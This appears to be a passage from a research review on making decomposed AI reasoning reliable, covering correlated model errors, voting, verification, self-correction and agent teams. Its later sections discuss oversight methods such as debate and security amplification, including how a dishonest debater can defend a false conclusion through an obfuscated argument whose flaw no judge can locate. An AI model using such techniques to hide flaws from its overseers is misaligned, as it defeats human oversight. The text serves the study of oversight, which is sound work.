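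Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree 82% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 91% of the time, they score 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. The full measure also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability that a model gives to each option. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups.

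Part of this trend could come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, competent models are all marked wrong for the same correct answer, which inflates agreement most among the best models. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the trend.

More recent models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, without internet access or tools. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help. That is true for someone who already knows which model is best, but the vote beat 11 of the 15 models and the average accuracy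 of about 75%. Weak models, the lowest of which scored 57.7%, also account for part of the gap between the vote and the best model.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the models collectively knew those answers, but with 15 models choosing among four options, some of the right answers were probably guesses.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculated the effective number of votes for a panel of nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were judged against the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Independent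 votes with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these sentences are ambiguous, so a model that disagrees with most people about them isn't clearly mistaken. But on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67.

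### What pairwise correlation leaves out

The effective number of votes depends only on correlations between pairs, which aren't enough to tell how accurate a vote will be. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, answer four yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes could fall in either of these patterns:

| Question | Wrong in pattern 1 | Wrong in pattern 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | nobody |
| 2 | X | Y and Z |
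| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | X and Y |

In both patterns, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter of them, as independence predicts. The correlation is zero and the effective number of votes is three. But the majority is wrong on one question in pattern 1 and on three in pattern 2. All three models are wrong on that one question in pattern 1, so no way of choosing among their answers could get it right.

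*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studied how often every model fails at once. No vote or other method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on a question they all get wrong. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models tested were wrong on the same 17, or 5.2%, so such a method could be right on at most 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. Seventeen problems are a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval for the observed share, from 3.0% to 8.1%, excludes that prediction.

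The prediction was accurate for pairs but got worse as Chen added models, until the observed rate for all 67 was about two and a half times the predicted one. A few questions that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern. They barely affect the correlation between two models, which often fail together anyway, but they account for nearly all the joint failures of a large group.

Many of these failures don't show up in multiple-choice tests. When 79 graduate-level science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, every model got the same ten questions wrong. With options, some model in a large group will usually guess right. Nodes in a decomposition tree mostly have to answer without options, so the written test is probably the better guide, although a panel of language models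 had to grade it.

### How much diversity helps

Repeated samples from one model are the easiest copies to produce and the most alike. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between samples from the best model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. At those correlations, three samples from the best model count as about 1.2 independent votes, and three answers from different models count as about 1.6. A vote among three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three samples from the best model.

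The similar accuracy mattered. When Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality, the vote was on average ten points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard test and two points less accurate on an easier one. Replacing a strong copy with a weaker but different model can therefore lower accuracy more than the added diversity raises it.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated what correlation costs when the number of models is unlimited. They treat each model's chance of error as the result of a difficulty shared by all models and a random part of its own. If each model is wrong with probability *q*, the error rate of even the best possible way of combining them can't fall below

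Φ(Φ⁻¹(*q*)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying, continuous tendencies to err. (This ρ is usually higher than the correlation *r* between right and wrong answers.) For models that are wrong 20% of the time, the floor is about 17% at ρ = 0.8 and 12% at ρ = 0.5. On medical questions, the researchers measured correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families.

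The gains in practice were smaller than these floors might suggest. Five models chosen for both accuracy and the new information each one added had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Another selection method, which put more weight on avoiding overlap, picked weak models early and did worse than the first. The floor may also be too low for large groups, since Chen found more joint failures than this kind of model predicts.

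A formula for two models explains why lower correlation often achieves so little. If they accept a false claim with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, both accept it with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Both models then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this joint acceptance to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) also found that the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when they paired models from different families instead of the same one, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. These figures come from simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With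 another type of classifier, joint acceptance was slightly higher across families than within them.

Kohli's results also suggest that choosing models from different families does not ensure independent errors. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families, and keeping only the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93. The best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

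A better approach may be to measure how differently models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models. Two texts that share structure take up less space when compressed together. The researchers then shuffled the characters and compressed the texts again to subtract the effect of length and choice of characters. Models whose answers shared less of the remaining structure were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Differences in meaning didn't predict this once the researchers controlled for structure.

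Majority votes among five models selected for this kind of diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy. Selecting the models required no questions with known answers, which is useful when a developer has none for the task. But the gain is small for a deep tree. Cutting the error rate at every node by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would raise the root accuracy of the example tree from 30% to 33%.

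Changing the prompt did even less in Kohli's experiment. Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the models' output left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. But Kohli changed the prompt for all nine models at once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when each copy gets a different wording. Varying the wording could help if a particular phrase causes the mistake, but not if the model has a fact wrong. A system can also remove some shared errors before the vote, as MAKER did by discarding suspiciously long replies.

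Different evidence or tools should help more with missing facts, but none of these experiments measured by how much. Several of the hardest questions about Colombian law depended on a document missing from the prompt or a court ruling too recent for the models' training data. More votes can't supply these, though a search might, and Manrique and colleagues recommend better models and authoritative sources over consensus. The copies would need to consult different sources for a vote to benefit fully, because an error in a shared input reaches all of them. In the train fare example, asking at the station would be a better check than having the friend open the same website.

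## Checking, rejecting and going back

When the couple asks at the station, the clerk judges a figure they already have rather than adding another vote. This is a *verification step*, which judges an answer and accepts it, rejects it or sends it back. Two numbers describe how well such a step works: its *detection rate*, the share of wrong answers it rejects, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of right answers it rejects.

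### What one check is worth

Suppose every node in the 121-node tree errs 5% of the time. A checker rejects 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and the node redoes each rejected answer independently until one passes. For 10,000 first attempts, the verdicts are:

| First attempts | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 right | 9,025 | 475 |
| 500 wrong | 100 | 400 |

Of the 9,125 accepted answers, 100 are wrong, or 1.1%. Later attempts go through the same check, so the answers finally passed up the tree have the same error rate. Root accuracy rises from about 0.2% to about 26%.

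Passing a check multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by (1 − detection rate)/(1 − false-alarm rate). In the example, that factor is 0.2/0.95 = 0.21, which lowers the odds from 1:19 to about 1:90. A checker that rejects right and wrong answers equally often leaves the odds unchanged, however strict it is.

More than half of the rejected answers were right, but these false alarms add little work, because a node needs only 1.1 attempts on average. A vote among three answers per node would raise the root's accuracy to 41%, but each node would need three answers instead of 1.1 answers and 1.1 checks. Adding a second check of the same quality would raise it to 75% if the two checkers' mistakes were independent.

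*VeryTrace* (2026) reports error rates for a system that translates written reasoning into a formal structure and checks it step by step. On grade-school mathematics, the system accepted 9.7% of flawed reasoning and rejected 11.4% of sound reasoning. A checker with those rates at every node would bring the example tree to 50%.

### When the checker misses the same mistakes

The detection rate that matters is the rate on the mistakes this particular answerer makes, which may be harder to spot than the mistakes in a developer's test set. If one model both answers and checks, a fact it has wrong can look right to it both times. With the false-alarm rate still at 5%, the gain shrinks quickly:

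| Detection rate on the node's own errors | Accepted answers that are wrong | Root accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.3% | 72% |
| 80% | 1.1% | 26% |
| 60% | 2.2% | 7% |
| 40% | 3.2% | 2% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 0.2% |

The second attempt may not be independent either. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) points out that a model that retries a mathematical problem may repeat its reasoning and reach the same wrong answer. Suppose half of the 5% error rate comes from nodes that the model always gets wrong. Each retry at those nodes gives the checker another chance to miss the error, and eventually it will. About 3% of the nodes' final answers are then wrong, and root accuracy is 2% instead of 26%.

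A limit on retries helps in this case. If the checker's verdicts on repeated attempts are independent, it rejects about half of hopeless nodes three times in a row, but only about one in 3,000 other nodes. Three rejections in a row are therefore a good reason to stop and ask a person or a better model.

### Checking a step, a merge or the result

Comparing a leaf with its bill checks a single step, and redoing the addition checks a merge against its inputs. A third kind of check compares the result with the world, regardless of how the tree reached it. Suppose the departing tenant of flat B says the flat costs 1,300 a month before travel. The couple's figures for rent and energy total only 1,220, so something is missing. This check reveals the gap left by the forgotten service charge, which the other two checks couldn't detect, but it doesn't show the couple which node to repair. For many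 root questions, no such comparison is possible until it is too late to change the decision.

A correct result doesn't guarantee correct steps. For *ProcessBench* (2024), people checked language models' solutions to math problems step by step. Among solutions with the right final answer, those to grade-school problems contained a wrong step 3.5% of the time, and those to the hardest of the four problem sets did 51.8% of the time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) therefore calls for scores on finding wrong steps as well as on judging final answers.

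Programs and models make different mistakes when they check answers. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), rule-based checkers can reject a right answer because it has an unexpected form, while superficial features of an answer can sway a model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) prefers programmed checks, such as whether each operation's output has the declared type, because a trained checker is opaque and other models can learn to exploit it. Programmed checks can check structure exhaustively, but a type check that accepts any number would accept 190 as a train fare even if that fare were wrong.

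### From labelled steps to the first error

Step-level checking took its current form in 2023, when Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They trained a checker, called a process reward model, on labels for the individual steps of mathematical solutions. Such checkers proved more reliable than ones trained only on final outcomes. *PRO-Step* (2026) credits Lightman and colleagues with first showing that checking steps this way improves mathematical reasoning.

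Human labels are expensive, so later researchers produced them automatically. One method lets a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This measures whether the step is a good place to continue from, so a wrong step can score well if the model tends to recover from it.

Researchers also had to decide how to label a step that reasons correctly from an earlier mistake. For *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators marked the first significant error and counted everything after it as wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of solutions to recent olympiad problems, also counts any step derived from a mistake as wrong. Unlike the per-node error rate, this rule counts a correct addition of a wrong train fare as an error. The rule helps in deciding whether to trust an answer, but correcting a tree also requires knowing which node to repair.

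*ProcessBench* tests whether a checker can find that node. For each of its 3,400 solutions, the checker must identify the earliest wrong step or judge the whole solution correct. As *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains, the final score is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, so a checker that accepts everything scores zero. In the original tests, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), trained step checkers mostly did poorly on problems harder than those in the standard sets. General models told to criticise each step often did better, and OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, did better than GPT-4o.

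Many of the errors in *ProcessBench* come in the first few steps, but early steps aren't necessarily harder. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that under a constant error rate, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution. The first error is then most likely to occur at step one, because a first error at step ten requires nine correct steps before it.

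A checker that reads forwards and stops at the first suspicious step may stop too late. If someone writes down a weekly fare as a monthly one, the figure can look plausible until a later step uses it. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this by checking whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can build on it. Where the two checks give different results, their method divides the steps more finely and checks again. It then lists up to five suspect steps, rewrites each one and tests whether the inconsistency disappears.

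With Qwen2.5-72B as the checker, this method correctly identified the first wrong step in 77% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems, compared with 71% for a method that only read forwards. But it also wrongly flagged 9% of the error-free solutions, compared with 3% for the forward-only method. With the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods identified the same number of errors. On medical reasoning with planted errors, this method identified only 27% to 42% of the errors, depending on the model, and one model wrongly flagged half of the error-free cases.

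Depth made errors harder to find. When Wang and colleagues increased the depth of arithmetic problems with a fixed structure from 2 to 8, their method's score fell from 98% to 57%, and the forward method's fell from 99% to 47%. These results are for Llama 3.3 70B, which is well behind current models. But if stronger checkers show the same pattern, checking will be least reliable in deep trees, where it is most needed.

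### Going back

*Backtracking* means finding the first wrong step, discarding what rests on it and continuing from the last sound point. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) distinguishes two ways a checker can misplace the first wrong step. It can pick a step that comes too late, so the system keeps the error and rebuilds on it, or one that comes too early, so the system discards good work.

Finding errors late in a chain can greatly increase the number of steps needed. Take a task of 1,000 steps with a 1% error rate per step and a checker that makes no mistakes. A system that checks every step and redoes the failed ones needs about 1,010 steps on average, and one that checks after every ten steps and redoes each failed block needs about 1,106. A system that checks only the final result and starts again after each failure needs about 23 million steps, because only about one attempt in 23,000 contains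 no errors.

A tree limits the damage because its branches don't depend on one another. If the system discovers a wrong leaf in the 121-node tree only at the root, it has to redo that leaf and the four merges above it, but it can keep the work of the other 116 nodes. A wrong split at the root is much worse, because all 120 nodes below it may have answered the wrong questions.

The system still has to find the wrong leaf. It can check the root's three subanswers, go down the branch that fails and repeat this at each level, which takes 12 checks instead of 121. But with the 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate from before, the checker would have only a 27% chance of flagging the branch containing the error, and no other, at all four levels. The detection rate would probably be lower near the root, because subanswers there cover more material than leaves do.

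Errors can form trees within a single model's written reasoning. In *FoE*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) had strong models mark the errors in reasoning traces and score how directly each earlier error led to each later one. An error that no earlier error had convincingly led to became the root of a new tree. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B's first solution contained about seven trees with about seven errors each.

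Correcting only the first visible error gains little if an earlier error caused it. When the researchers corrected only the errors that a root error had caused, the root error went on producing new ones. Correcting the root error slowed the growth of errors, even when it had already caused others.

Telling a model about its mistake doesn't ensure that it discards the reasoning that depended on it. Jiang and colleagues inserted a remark pointing out an early error. While the model was still working on its first solution, it made a real correction 67% of the time. In later solutions it did so only about 5% of the time, and in 64% of cases it changed the wording but kept reasoning from the wrong result. A decomposition tree has an advantage here because the affected subanswers can be deleted and their questions asked again in fresh contexts.

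### Models that revise their own answers

A model can also check itself without outside help. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) reported that models often failed to improve their reasoning this way. Some gains others had reported depended on telling the model when its answer was wrong, which amounts to giving it a perfect checker.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that the outcome depends on the task. They asked five models to answer, then to review and revise their own answers. From the published counts, one can work out what share of wrong answers each model corrected and what share of right answers it lost:

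| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5: corrected | Claude Haiku 4.5: lost | Gemini Pro: corrected | Gemini Pro: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles that are easy to check | 74% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 20% | 38% | 25% | 3% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 12% | 77% | 16% | 27% |

In the logic puzzles, the model had to set each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions was satisfied. A solution is hard to find but easy to check by going through the list. On the expert questions, Haiku lost most of its right answers, yet its accuracy rose from 11% to 13.5% because so few answers were right to begin with. Many of those were probably guesses, which would explain why Haiku lost so many of them.

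Most nodes in a useful tree have to be right before any revision, so revision has many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. If 95% of answers are right, revision improves accuracy only if the model is more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Haiku met this condition on the logic puzzles but not on the other two tasks in the table.

Newer models revise their answers while reasoning, before they give a final one. *AhaPro* (2026) tracked these revisions on Chinese picture puzzles. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 initially wrong answers and spoiled 6 of 101 initially right ones, a clear net gain. Gemini 3.5 Flash had no net gain once the researchers excluded one correction between two nearly identical phrases. At a node that is initially right 95% of the time, revising at Qwen 3.8 Max's rates would lower accuracy by more than four percentage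 points. However, a model would probably spoil fewer right answers on questions it finds easy.

Models sometimes correct an error without showing the correction in their written reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning about grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, models of the DeepSeek-R1 family left the error in the text but still gave the right final answer. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B openly corrected 43% of these errors, and 82% of those in harder problems. An overseer who checks only the written steps would reject many of the R1 models' right answers.

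Reasoning models often write several solutions before they settle on an answer. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the later solutions seem to have been mostly wasted effort. When the researchers cut them off and changed nothing else, accuracy moved by at most 0.2 percentage points for any of seven models on any of five benchmarks, while the text became 30% to 64% shorter. Jiang and colleagues argue that later solutions do more harm than good, since they overturned a right first solution more often than they corrected a wrong one, but the small change in accuracy suggests that the harm is small.

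### Auditing branches instead of counting votes

A checker can also choose among several attempts that disagree. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, merge the reasoning of several agents into one tree. Agents share a path while their steps mean the same thing and branch off where they differ. At each branching point, an auditor model reads the shared part and the next few steps of each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch. This tree contains alternative solutions to one question, so a single good path is enough, whereas a decomposition tree usually needs all its branches.

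The audit was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote, averaged over four agent systems and four benchmarks. A model that judged complete solutions did no better than the vote, which suggests that narrowing the comparison to the point of disagreement helps. The auditor's special training, which included cases where the majority was wrong, may also have contributed.

The audit is most useful when copies share a mistake and outvote a correct minority. A majority vote is always wrong in these cases, while the audit found the right answer in 65% of them on grade-school problems and 82% on a set of competition problems. But if the auditor makes one wrong choice near the start, it can permanently discard the correct path, so Yang and colleagues let it keep several branches open. If these branches end in different answers, the auditor may solve the problem itself, so some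 of the gain could come from an extra attempt rather than better checking. The experiments used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### Teams of agents with and without a central checker

The best-known figures on checking in agent systems come from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose outputs the system joins together without comparing them
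- centralised teams, where a coordinator assigns subtasks and checks the results
- decentralised teams, whose members debate one another's answers
- hybrid teams, with a coordinator and some direct exchange between members

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks and eight of them on two more. With five arrangements each, this gave 260 configurations, all with the same tools and prompts and a matched computing budget. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate:

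| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Across the six benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%. The centralised team did best on financial analysis, with a success rate of 63.1%. One agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings.

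The planning task was to craft objects in the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object. In a centralised team, one agent handled the recipe, another handled the inventory, which everyone could already see, and a third did the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between agents used up a budget that the single agent could spend on reasoning.

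Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. The researchers derived these factors from the tokens in execution traces, as estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factors can't be comparisons of how often the teams fail, because single agents failed 53% of the time on average and no team could fail 17 times as often.

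They put the ratio of the team's task failure rate to the single agent's at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the paper give ratios of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for centralised teams. In the paper's statistical model of performance, the amplification factor had no significant effect of its own. The independent team is also a weak baseline, because it never compares its agents' answers, even by voting.

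Central coordination reduced some kinds of error. Coordinated agents left out something they needed in 8% of cases, compared with 16–25% for single agents. The rate of accumulated numerical errors fell less, from 21–24% to 18%. The coordinator also splits the task and merges the results, so these figures don't isolate the effect of its checks.

The finding the researchers consider most robust is that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold gave the right prediction in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark for software engineering and command-line tasks. The statistical support is weaker than they suggest. The term that passes their strictest tests shows only that teams do well where single agents do well, and the term for the threshold is no longer significant once they account for having only six benchmarks.

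In a smaller test on web research, centralised teams did better when the stronger model handled the subtasks than when it was the coordinator. This suggests that, at least on that one benchmark, improving the answers helped more than improving the checker.

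## Errors that no single step reveals

The error rates so far are for accidental errors. Suppose the couple's question about damp is answered by the letting agent for flat B, who earns a commission if they take it. The agent needs to give only one wrong answer, and can pick one that will decide their choice and that they can't easily check.

### Accidents, chosen errors and rare bad questions

Averages describe accidental errors well, but they are little use for predicting the effect of errors that someone places on purpose. Suppose every merge in the 121-node tree takes a majority and never fails, and the leaves should all agree. If each leaf is wrong 20% of the time by accident, about 16 of the 81 leaves are wrong, but the root is wrong only about once in 46,000 trees. Someone who could choose which 16 leaves are wrong could make the root wrong every time, because a wrong majority needs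 only two of three branches, which over four levels takes 2⁴ = 16 wrong leaves. If every merge instead needs all its subanswers to be right, one wrong leaf is enough to make the root wrong.

A node can also fail badly on a rare input without anyone intending it. Suppose a model gives a disastrous answer to one question in 10,000. A developer who tests it on 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of never seeing one of these failures. The 121-node tree will encounter such a question about 1% of the time, but a tree of depth 8, with 9,841 nodes, will encounter one 63% of the time. These figures assume that the questions arise by chance. Someone who controls the original question, or a document that the tree reads, may be able to trigger the failure every time. Voting gives little protection, because every copy of the model receives the same bad question.

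### Security amplification

Christiano proposed *security amplification* as a companion to reliability amplification, to deal with rare bad inputs. He measures a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly. Each round of amplification is meant to multiply that difficulty. If every round doubles it, a bad input is about 1,000 times as hard to find after ten rounds, compared with 11 times as hard if every round only adds the original difficulty.

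His candidate method, meta-execution, is a decomposition tree in which no node reads the whole input. Suppose a model fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. If some nodes read single words and others work with descriptions of what the words mean, perhaps no node reads the phrase. Nodes can also vary their wording at random when they write to each other, so whoever wrote the input can't control exactly what the other nodes read.

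Several requirements remain open. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano says a proof would have to establish that all questions below some level of complexity are safe, and that the group stays corrigible (roughly, open to correction) as long as each member does. The second is far from obvious, since a group can carry out a harmful plan that no member recognises from the fragment it sees. Some bad arguments might also remain convincing however finely the tree divides them. The method needs a starting system that is already fairly secure, and it removes only weaknesses inherited from people, not those that training introduces. Christiano later concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own.

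### Obfuscated arguments

A tree can also reach a false conclusion when no single step, examined alone, gives a reason to reject it. Researchers found this problem while studying debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and follow one branch of the argument down to a claim small enough for a person to judge. Researchers hoped that a few such branches could show whether a whole tree could be trusted.

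In 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, described what they called the *obfuscated arguments problem*:

1. A debater defends a false conclusion with many subclaims that together imply it.
2. Since the conclusion is false, at least one subclaim must be false.
3. Both debaters know that there is a flaw, but neither knows where.
4. The honest debater can say only that each subclaim has a small chance of being false, and a judge who examines one will almost always find it sound.

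Suppose exactly one of 100 subclaims is false, and nobody has any idea which. Each subclaim is then 99% likely to be true. A judge who accepts any step that is at least 95% likely to be true will accept all 100, and with them a conclusion that is certainly false. If errors were independent, all 100 subclaims would be true 37% of the time. Here that chance is zero, which is the worst case the union bound allows.

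The judge can't simply distrust arguments of this kind, because an honest one can look the same:

| | Honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | true | false |
| True subclaims | 100 | 99 |
| Critic's stated belief in each subclaim | 99% | 99% |
| Chance that one random check finds a flaw | 0% | 1% |

In both cases, the critic insists there is a flaw but can't point to it. Checking ten of the 100 subclaims at random would miss the false one 90% of the time. Checking all 100 works only if the judge is very reliable, since a judge who errs 1% of the time will wrongly reject an average of one subclaim per honest argument of this length.

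For example, a quick test can show that a large number has factors without finding them. If someone claims that the number has no factors below some value X and none above it, one of these subclaims must be false, but finding out which may be as hard as factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to make a real debate fail, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that a flaw in the test's proof would be much easier to find than a factor.

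Barnes and Christiano were more worried by debates between people about physics problems, such as one about icebergs. As far as they could tell, a debater could defend a wrong answer with an obfuscated argument on every problem they were studying. Near the top of these trees, it was unclear which half contained the mistake. Honest arguments were also long. Two already had about 30 nodes with less than half the tree written out, and the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they considered too much to ask.

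These observations show that the problem can arise in ordinary language, but not how common it is. Barnes acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. The problem is also harder than the one in Ought's experiment, where judges overlooked missing evidence that a reader of the whole review could have noticed.

The problem can also arise without two debaters. Barnes points out that a split in an amplification tree can include questions that the model can't answer. An overseer can't always tell such a tree from a sound one without working through the entire tree.

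### Refusing fragile arguments

A judge doesn't have to accept a conclusion just because each step is plausible. The simplest response is to reject any argument whose steps are unlikely to all be true. A judge who multiplied the stated probabilities would get 37% for the 100-step argument and reject it.

The honest argument in the table has the same stated probabilities, so the judge would reject it too. Barnes and Christiano don't dispute that a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but they object that this would discard true conclusions along with false ones. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by short arguments, or by arguments that can contain a few flaws and still be correct.

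Another reply is that the flaw may not be hard to find. If the honest debater can show that any mistake would have been easy to spot, the critic's failure to find one is evidence that there isn't one. This works for the primality test, but less well when an expert's confidence comes from having seen hundreds of similar problems, because a layperson can't check that experience.

### Paying for errors in the estimate

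*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the critic doesn't have to find the flaw, since nobody may be able to. One side, the *prover*, splits the claim into subclaims, and the other, the *estimator*, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. The prover gains the size of the error if the direction is right and loses it if the direction is wrong. Human judgment decides this at the bottom of the tree, while higher up the estimator's new probabilities are used to check its previous ones.

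In the obfuscated example, the estimator can assign each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and still recognize that exactly one is false, so it gives the conclusion a probability of zero. Suppose a prover who doesn't know which subclaim is false picks one and says that 99% is too low. The prover gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in 1% of cases, so the average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Saying "too high" also gains nothing on average.

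An honest prover faces the reverse problem. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, but a dishonest estimator gives exactly the same probabilities. The estimator is wrong by 100 percentage points about the conclusion, but by only one point about each subclaim, so the prover has almost nothing to collect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer has at most a chance ε of being changed from its true value, the answer above changes with probability at most

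ρ × ε

no matter how the changes are correlated. If a conclusion needs all 100 subclaims, ρ is 100, since changing one at random changes each only 1% of the time but always overturns the conclusion. Now suppose the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Overturning it means reversing a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Each favourable study must then change at least 25% of the time on average, so ρ is 4. An estimator who is completely wrong about this conclusion has to be wrong by at least 25 points about some study.

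For a tree of depth *d*, the researchers prove two main results:

- An honest prover with a ρ-stable tree, who can answer every question in it, earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For any prover, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computation can hold the prover's average reward to about *c*/ρ^(*d*+1), where *c* is the share of original questions that the prover answers correctly.

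Wrong answers therefore lower the prover's reward. The second result doesn't need stability, so a false argument still doesn't benefit the prover when the split is fragile. Fragility does reduce usefulness, because true conclusions that have only fragile arguments may lose too. The size of the reward also matters for training. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 4, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is about one thousandth, but with ρ = 100 it is one ten-billionth, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

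The main theorem in the original version contained an error, which came from defining stability through conditional probabilities. A July 2026 revision corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability. The results are practical only for narrow splits, because the bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per split, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

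In response to *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the plain-language summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but argued that the method doesn't solve the original examples, because stability excludes exactly those arguments that need every step. Barnes also suggested that the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence, which would have made their arguments more stable.

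Irving agreed that the paper shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of the problem. He also confirmed that the proof needs both sides to have similar knowledge, so it doesn't cover a prover who knows where the flaw is and can hide it from the estimator. In reply to another commenter, he acknowledged that systematic bias in the human judgments could undermine the scheme.

### How far random checks can go

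In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, followed with a simpler design in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The first debater splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. The critic can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues there, so the critic never needs to know which subclaim is false.

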